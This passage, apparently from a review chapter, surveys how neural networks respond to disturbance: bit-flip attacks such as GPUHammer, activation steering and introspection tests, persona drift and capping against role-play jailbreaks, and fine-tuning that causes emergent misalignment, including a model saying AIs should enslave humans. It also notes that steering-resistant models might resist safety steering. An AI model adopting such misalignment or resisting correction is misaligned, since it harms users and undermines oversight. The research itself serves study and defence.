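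The controller's weights stay fixed throughout, but its memory changes how it responds, so testers have to decide whether to clear the memory between trials. They can clear it to measure how the controller handles new damage, or keep it to measure how much the controller improves with experience of the same damage.

In 2025, Skild AI, the robotics company that Pathak co-founded, released videos of its controller keeping robots walking with jammed joints and severed legs. The company says it trained the controller on 100,000 simulated bodies. The videos show that the controller can recover from such damage under conditions the company chose, but estimating how often it recovers would require a count of every attempt, including the falls.

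### Bit errors in large networks

Large neural networks run on thousands of chips, some of which are faulty. The most troublesome faults are silent ones, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any corruption nobody noticed.

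Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They ran the same training on a faulty machine and a healthy one, and arranged the calculations so that two healthy machines would give identical results and any difference would come from the fault. Most errors in individual calculations were small. Over a longer period, though, the faulty machines produced models with different weights, and some caused sudden jumps in the training error. Models can have different weights even when their final scores are similar.

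The harm from a single wrong bit depends greatly on which bit it is. A common format stores each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale), and seven for the finer digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the first exponent bit changes it to about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

The effect of damage also depends on which weight is hit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one particular weight to zero in a model with about seven billion weights destroyed its ability to write sensible text and reduced its test scores to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered its scores by only a few percentage points. Rosenblatt's prediction that damage spreads thinly over everything a network has learned is therefore a poor guide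 to the worst case, even if it holds for most weights. Random testing would probably miss such a weight. A tester who deleted a million randomly chosen weights, one at a time, would have about one chance in 7,000 of hitting it.

An attacker can flip bits in memory deliberately. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this to an Nvidia graphics processor by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. A single flip in the exponent of one weight cut the accuracy of image-recognition networks from as high as 80% to below 1%. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and reverse a single flip, blocked the attack but slowed the networks by up to 10%.

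## Disturbing a language model while it writes

A flipped bit changes a network's weights and stays there until someone corrects it. A tester can also leave the weights alone and change a language model's activations while it writes. The usual method is activation steering. A language model passes each token (a short piece of text, often a whole word) through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its results to a running list of several thousand numbers. If $h$ is this list after some layer, the tester replaces it with

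$$h + b\,v,$$

where $v$ is a list of the same length, called a steering vector, and $b$ sets the strength of the push. The later layers then work from the altered numbers. To make a vector for bread, a tester can record the activations while the model reads a request to talk about bread, then subtract the average for requests about other things. A moderate push makes the model bring up bread, and a very strong one makes it write gibberish.

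Steering suits disturbance tests because the tester knows the exact direction, size and timing of the disturbance, and the prompt contains no sign of it. Testers usually steer the model at every token, so the disturbance is continuous. If the model returns to its subject, it does so while still being steered.

### Restarts under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models steered off topic return to the question. They asked five models with public weights 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, has about 70 billion weights. While a model answered, they steered it towards an unrelated subject. They took the steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, some of them interpretable,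 such as one for culinary terms. They left out features that were already active in a normal answer to the question.

Models are more sensitive to some features than to others, so the researchers set the steering strength for each feature separately. A second language model, the judge, scored answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers looked for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30. Without steering, answers averaged about 90. The judge also split an answer into separate attempts wherever the tested model explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right". An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

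In one case, Llama was pushed towards body positions while answering a question about probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its responses, and each of the other four models did so in under 1%. Across 7,892 unsteered trials no model restarted even once, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The rates for Llama-3.3-70B under different conditions were:

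| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Steered, 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steered, with an instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The Wikipedia vectors show that restarts are not a quirk of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers found the 26 features by comparing activity when a question was paired with its own answer and when it was paired with the answer to a different question. Switching these features off cut restarts by 25%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts. About half of the 26 were no more active in mismatched answers than in matched ones, so the group does not simply detect when an answer strays off topic. In a check on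 20 new questions, recoveries fell from about 12 to 9 in roughly 240 responses each, but this check is too small to add much.

The instruction was to stop and return to the subject if the model noticed itself straying. With the instruction, the model restarted four times as often, but the share of restarts that led to a better answer stayed at about half. Training a smaller Llama on written examples of self-correction also made restarts more common without raising the share that succeeded.

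Recovery depends on the strength of the push. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker pushes left little to correct, and stronger ones left the model unable to write coherently. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact peak is uncertain because the highest restart rate, 2.7%, came from only six responses, out of about 226 at each strength.

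The restart count misses models that drift back to their subject without saying so, and models that never leave it. The low rates for the smaller models therefore show only that they rarely correct themselves in words. The researchers also tried a judge that gave credit for gradual returns, but it was unreliable. Responses it rated 8 or more out of 10 averaged 3.3 from a human rater.

The 3.8% is also a share of all responses, including those that had nothing to recover from. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If the good ones scored 90 and the bad ones 0, an average of 30 would mean that a third of responses never went wrong, and the recovery rate among the rest would be 5.7%. The comparison between models is also uneven. The researchers steered the largest model about 41% of the way through its layers, because recovery was easier to see there, and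 most of the others at about 60%. Steering earlier leaves more layers that can counteract it.

### Reading the text or sensing the push

A restart could mean that something inside the model detects the disturbance. It could also be ordinary text prediction, since people who have written three sentences of nonsense often then apologize, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce that pattern.

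To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model, without steering, continue them as its own. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model corrected itself on the same questions only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections helped. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not keep the steered counts for each length of text. Still, off-topic text is clearly enough to trigger a correction, and steering seems to make corrections rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

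Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The push continues after the restart, yet the model often keeps to the question. The text itself could again be the reason, because a few sentences about fitted sheets make further sentences about fitted sheets more likely. The researchers scored three kinds of steered writing for relevance, using 447 episodes of recovery:

- Answers started from nothing averaged 8.7.
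- Continuations of an on-topic passage, written without steering and matched in length, averaged 30.4.
- The model's own text after a restart averaged 54.5.

An on-topic passage therefore accounts for about half of the gain (21.8 of 45.8 points). The rest might come from an internal process that opposes the push, or the correction might be more helpful context than an ordinary passage.

Selection may explain part of it too. If all 447 episodes were successful recoveries, as the researchers' definition suggests, they had already selected the text after each restart for turning out well, while the other two conditions were fresh attempts. A fairer test would sample new continuations from the moment of each restart, including those that failed.

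### Asking a model whether something has changed

A tester can look for an internal signal more directly by asking the model about the disturbance before its own text could reveal it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models at Anthropic, which develops them. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey injected the vector for one of 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly.

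Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through its layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Sometimes it denied an injection while showing its influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported nothing unusual and added that the ocean was calm.

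In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the bread vector earlier in the conversation, the model said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. A disturbance that alters those activations can defeat this kind of check.

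Later work supports the claim that models can detect an injected concept more strongly than the claim that they can name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two very large open-weight models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could read the content of the injection, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to that content.

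Some of the yes answers came from a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions. Under injection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald found that it reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same layer. The problem can be worse in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no test is unreliable for them because injection can push the model towards yes whatever the question. The paper checks for this by asking whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

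Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these as injections too. When offered three answers (a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations or neither), they could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. This is a strong reason not to call the ability introspection, but it matters less for recovery, which does not require identifying the cause of a disturbance. A thermostat responds to cold without detecting that a window is open, and the homeostat corrected faults that no part of it represented.

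The best evidence for an internal signal comes from a test that keeps the text identical and needs no judge. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three models a list of ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and the researchers read its choice from the probabilities for the first token of its reply. On average, the models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random vectors of the same size did not work, so the models were not just reacting to the size of the disturbance. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these rates are for favourable cases. False alarms also varied greatly, and with the digit labels shuffled,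 the Llama model correctly answered "none" on only 13% of clean trials.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. One small group influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two later heads helped select the position. When the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those from an undisturbed run, the model reported fewer changes, even if the later heads still had the position.

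A model can also carry such a signal without reporting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to the injection and switch off others that normally produce the answer "no". It also reports that removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Before its training as an assistant, the model said yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection. A similar model learned to tell the difference during training on pairs of better and worse answers.

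These experiments make it likely that some models have an internal signal for certain disturbances, but they do not show that the signal helps a model recover. Zou and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect steering and found that detecting it was separate from resisting it. In the steering experiments, the model's own off-topic text is still the simplest explanation for most restarts.

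### When other parts compensate

Some recovery inside a network needs no detection. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

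*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, compensates when some of its attention heads are removed. The task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to". Three heads copy the right name, Anna, to the output, and two later heads lower its score. Suppose the copying heads add 3 points in favour of Anna and the later heads subtract 1.5. Without the copying heads, the later heads have less to suppress and might subtract only 0.5. The total then falls by 2 points instead of 3, and no part of the network has to detect that the copying heads are missing. In GPT-2 Small, the two later heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

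Such repair is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in the later layers had substitutes, but removing one of these heads still caused a small, measurable loss. A tester who removes a part and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the part did little.

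A tester can find which attention heads a repair depends on by disturbing the input and the network together. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupts 10% to 50% of the input and, in one layer at a time, makes at least half of the heads attend equally to all earlier tokens. If the model can no longer work around the corruption, those heads were probably part of the repair.

### Errors in written reasoning

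Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. A tester can change one of these steps and let the model continue.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open-weight models and 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or misled the model with a wrong step, a false fact or the start of reasoning about something else. The model then continued eight times, and passed if at least five of the eight answers were right.

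Most models passed nearly every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, did worst. Results were similar on science and logic problems. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. But the pass rule is lenient, because a model could fail three times in eight and still count as robust.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. When a strong model, QwQ-32B, took over a disturbed chain from the weakest model, it passed 97% of the time. The weakest model passed only 67% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B.

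After a disturbance, the models wrote more sentences expressing doubt, often beginning with "Wait". Such sentences made up about 15% of undisturbed reasoning. Rewording a chain without changing its content halved this share and caused the most consistent drop in correct answers. But rewording altered everything the model had written so far, while the other changes affected only one step, so the loss of doubt may not have caused the drop. Adding the word "Wait" directly after a disturbance is a better test of whether doubt produces recovery. On logic problems, this raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when the disturbance had switched the model to an unrelated subject early in the chain. For most other disturbances it added three points or less, so the model usually recovered about as well without it.

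Recovery also makes the reasoning longer, which the final answer doesn't show. Wikipedia text lengthened the rest of the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Not all of the extra length is repair. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, when there was nothing to fix.

Studies disagree about when an error does the most harm. Von Recum and colleagues found early disturbances worse. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) inserted a wrong first step and found that accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%. However, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that errors do more damage near the end, when the model has settled on a line of reasoning. The results may be compatible, since an early error can start the model on a wrong line of reasoning and a late one leaves little room to detect it before the answer. Which does more harm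 probably depends on the kind of error and how much the model can still write.

The nine models all date from the first half of 2025, so these results may understate how well current ones recover. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on closed models because, as *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* explains, the developers of those models generally let users insert a wrong step only in the question, where the model reads it as someone else's mistake.

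Models may also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, and changing the text would not directly affect that part. If a model gives the right answer after a tester inserts an error, it may have corrected the error, or it may have worked out the answer in its activations without relying on the altered step. Like the flat temperature trace of Ashby's water-bath, the result is ambiguous unless the tester knows that the disturbance reached the process being tested.

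### Conversations that change a model's character

An ordinary conversation can also push a model out of its normal condition. Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, but the models can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model moves from the assistant role. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for normal behaviour to get a single direction, the assistant axis. A low position along this axis means the model is behaving less like the assistant.

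Other language models then played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users were not trying to break any rules.

The latest message mattered most, although the word "drift" suggests a slow slide. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the next turn, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. If the position mostly follows the latest message, a change of subject should bring the model back, as it did in one conversation. A user told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. A series of requests for ordinary explanations then returned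 it to its normal range. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns, though it might have been more likely to refuse that request anyway.

Position on the axis is an imperfect measure of good behaviour. Models gave harmful answers more often when they were farther from the default, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon was more harmful. Whether a model should always return to its default is a separate question.

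To hold a model near its default, Lu and colleagues used "activation capping". With $v$ as the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as the lowest position allowed, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0),$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the model's current position along the axis. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule raises it to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Like a thermostat, it acts only when the measured quantity is too low, whereas ordinary steering pushes all the time.

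The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a role to draw out harmful answers. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping several neighbouring layers together cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so capping could work somewhat less well on new prompts.

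They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama 3.3 70B had ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages word for word, although a real user would have reacted to the changed replies.

Steering can also counter bad instructions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes two models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering restored the wanted behaviour, and methods that adjusted to the model's current activations harmed its other abilities less than a uniform push did. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model able to resist irrelevant steering might also resist steering meant to make it safer. Their experiments only steered models towards irrelevant subjects,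 so how often this would happen is unknown.

A cap's effect also depends on the conditions in which it was calibrated. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that limits set in English do not carry over to other languages. If a model's normal position in another language is well above the English limit, the model can drift a long way before the cap acts. If its normal position is below the limit, the cap pushes on the model even when it is behaving normally.

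## Disturbing a trained model by training it further

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Unlike steering, it changes the weights, and the change stays until more training alters them again. To use fine-tuning as a disturbance, a tester measures some behaviour, trains the model until the behaviour changes, and then trains it back, either on opposite examples or on something unrelated. The main results are how many examples each direction takes and what is still different at the end.

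Hysteresis is a difference that remains after the tester has reversed the push. Suppose half the film reviews a model writes are cheerful. Training on 1,000 cheerful reviews raises this to 90%, and training on 200 gloomy ones brings it back to 50%. If the model now needs only 300 cheerful reviews to reach 90% again, the first round of training has left a lasting effect that doesn't show in the 50% score. The counts are comparable only if each example changes the weights by a similar amount in both directions and the tester stops training as soon as the model reaches the target.

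In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them to produce twists again. Within 30 to 300 steps of this retraining, the error fell to a level that comparison models never reached. The first round of training had hidden the models' ability to recognise a twist without removing it.

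### The pull of earlier training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from the much larger body of text they first trained on, a tendency it calls elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives the next token a probability $p$ can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/16 takes four. A model of limited size that compresses several sets of text together saves the most bits by fitting the largest set well.

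Suppose the model has trained on a large set of $n_1$ examples and a small set of $n_2$, and someone adds a little of a third kind. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the resulting losses of compression on the first two sets. Under the paper's assumptions, and up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx \frac{n_1}{n_2}.$$

If the original training text is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning set, the same disturbance does roughly a thousand times more damage to what the model learned in fine-tuning than to what it learned from the original text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less.

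The theorem describes a model trained on all three sets mixed together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, and the most recent examples usually have an influence far out of proportion to their number. If only the size of each set mattered, a few thousand examples could hardly have changed the model's behaviour. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to look for elasticity than as an estimate of its strength.

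Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a wanted behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the wanted training scored higher on that behaviour at first, but their scores then fell faster and levelled off at a lower point. The initial fall was also faster in larger models, among sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and it was faster in a small model saved after 3 trillion tokens of original training than in the same model saved after 2 trillion.

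A fast initial fall is weak evidence of a pull towards the original behaviour, because most learners change fastest when they are furthest from their target. That tendency does not so easily explain why the models with more positive training ended lower.

Another of their experiments compared copies saved at different stages of fine-tuning. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from almost nothing to about 0.1. This could mean a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. It could also mean the earlier copies' answers were more predictable, which would lower the error for any model trained on them.

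Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have another explanation, which depends on what the model currently predicts and not directly on how much text it once trained on. Probabilities must add up to 1, so training on anything new takes probability away from the model's current answers, and it takes most from the likeliest ones. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token, the pull on the share $S$ of good answers is proportional to

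$$-S\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j r_j^2.$$

Here $q_i$ is the fraction of the model's good answers that are answer $i$, and $r_j$ is the same fraction for bad answer $j$. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and its bad answers vary so widely that the second sum is close to zero. The pull is about $-0.9$ if every good answer is the same sentence, and about $-0.09$ if the good answers are split equally among ten sentences.

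To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers of increasing variety, from one fixed sentence to replies rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on general instructions unrelated to safety. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster. Unrelated examples test for a pull better than opposite ones do, because they are not chosen to weaken the behaviour. They may not be entirely neutral, though, since most answers in general instruction data comply with the request.

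### Differences behind an equal score

Huang and colleagues also ran the most careful test for hysteresis. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the score returned to its original level, and then trained towards the same behaviour again. For safety, they picked the step where the score was within half a percentage point of its starting value. They varied the length of the first stage and repeated each run with three random seeds.

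The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This happened with safe answers, with positive and negative film reviews, and with harmful advice. The researchers also measured how well the reversed models still predicted the text from the first stage. Converted into a typical probability per token and averaged over the three runs, the results for safe answers in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, were:

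| Steps of safety training before the reversal | Typical probability per token of the safe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 128 | 32% |
| 256 | 33% |
| 512 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 35% |

All five models gave safe answers about equally often. The largest difference in the table is between the top two rows, but the model in the top row had not gone through the reversal either, and training on similar conversations could also have raised its figure. The rise from 32% to 35% is cleaner evidence of a lasting effect, though it is small. Elasticity alone doesn't explain it, because a model that had simply sprung back would show no effect from the length of the first stage.

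A model's original behaviour can also return without its weights returning to their original values. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models that had a steering direction built into their weights. Even when the behaviour largely reverted, fine-tuning had undone only 0.4% of the steering edit's weight change on average, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but these changes mostly did not run opposite to the edit. Similarly, Ashby's ring of three homeostat units recovered by reversing a different connection from the one Ashby had reversed.

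The order of training settings may also have a lasting effect. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tests this with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its starting version. One group of models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, and ended up worse at logic. The paper attributes this to damage from the higher setting that lowering it could not repair. But the second group also trained for twice as long, which can itself harm a model's abilities, and there were only five runs per group. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

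### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can disturb much more than the behaviour it targets. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful advice and said that AIs should enslave humans when asked ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers intended, compared with none of the original model's answers.

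Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code. It also did not appear when the user in the training data had asked for the insecure code, for example for teaching, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. They suggest that the model learned something about the intentions of an assistant that supplies such code without warning. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

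How often training on insecure code causes misalignment depends on the model and the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% instead of 20% on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two runs. They used a strict standard, counting only misalignment beyond any caused by training on secure code.

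They also found that the misalignment appeared only after the models had learned most of the task. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers had measurably changed. Across the affected runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average, though in one run it had learned only 75%. They conclude that stopping early can usually prevent the problem.

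Betley and colleagues doubt this. In their runs with a 32-billion-weight model, skill at the task also began to change before misalignment appeared, but it kept improving afterwards, so stopping early would have lost some of that improvement. The two groups disagree about how much a model has left to learn when misalignment begins, which probably varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein's safe checkpoints are those where they found no statistically significant harm, so a small effect could already have been present.

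### Reversing the misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested how easily the damage could be reversed. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, though 35 steps of four would be 140.) When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the same number of steps. They call this "emergent re-alignment", because narrow training on good examples also had broad effects.

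On a wider set of questions, all the bad behaviours became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the spread of bad behaviour more than they remove the original habit of writing insecure code.

Misaligning the model probably took less than fifty times as many examples as repairing it. The ratio of about fifty counts all 6,000 examples in the training set, but misalignment can begin well before the end of training.

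Later experiments mostly confirm that repair doesn't need matching examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pairs 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of good examples, and reports little misalignment after most combinations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an exception in a 32-billion-weight model. Training the model on a narrow skill reduced the misalignment from two datasets that had weakened that skill, but not the misalignment from bad medical advice, which had improved the skill. Repair may therefore depend on restoring something the first training damaged, but this hypothesis is based on only three datasets and one model and needs more testing.

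Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for hysteresis by training a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment from the first round of risky advice, and the model then stayed aligned through the second. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, and they report that the rapid repair largely disappeared too.

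Huang and colleagues returned misaligned models to their original scores and found that, rather than gaining immunity, the models became misaligned again faster if the first round of harmful training had been longer. Comparing models at equal scores strengthens their evidence, but they used only 44 questions to do so. Rao and colleagues' experience is a good reason to match the length and style of the examples as well.

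Training before the disturbance may limit how far the damage spreads. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and caution, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. They did the same to an earlier version that had not gone through this reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores fell as follows:

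| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether the rewarded traits were responsible, because the earlier version had no reinforcement learning at all. Most of that training had nothing to do with those traits, and any long reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change.

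### Networks that stop learning

These experiments reverse a model's training only once or twice. Over hundreds or thousands of changes, a network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with a long series of picture-sorting tasks. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network. On early tasks, networks reached up to 88% accuracy on new pictures. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

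In another experiment, the tasks did get harder. A network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier training helped at first, but after about 40 kinds the old network fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Without the new networks, the researchers could not have separated the effect of lost plasticity from the effect of harder tasks.

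They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard learning method, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt.

Many units in the failing networks had become dormant. In a common type of network, a unit outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to more than zero. If a unit outputs zero for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training doesn't adjust them and the unit stays off. The weights of the remaining units also kept growing, and the units became more alike in what they responded to.

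### Restoring the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. It trains the network by backpropagation, the standard method, but at each step it also gives new random weights to a tiny proportion of the least used units. Like the homeostat's stepping switch, it replaces values that aren't working with random ones, but it leaves the useful parts of the network alone. With it, the picture-sorting networks kept their ability to learn throughout the tests, and the growing network no longer fell behind the new one.

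A simpler remedy, L2 regularization, moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step, much as leakage does in an adaptive controller. It preserved plasticity in many of the experiments. But on the constant floor it kept the robot's weights so small that the robot could not settle firmly on a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation did better overall, but in the walking experiments it needed a little L2 regularization, because its results otherwise depended heavily on the settings. Several popular methods, including dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

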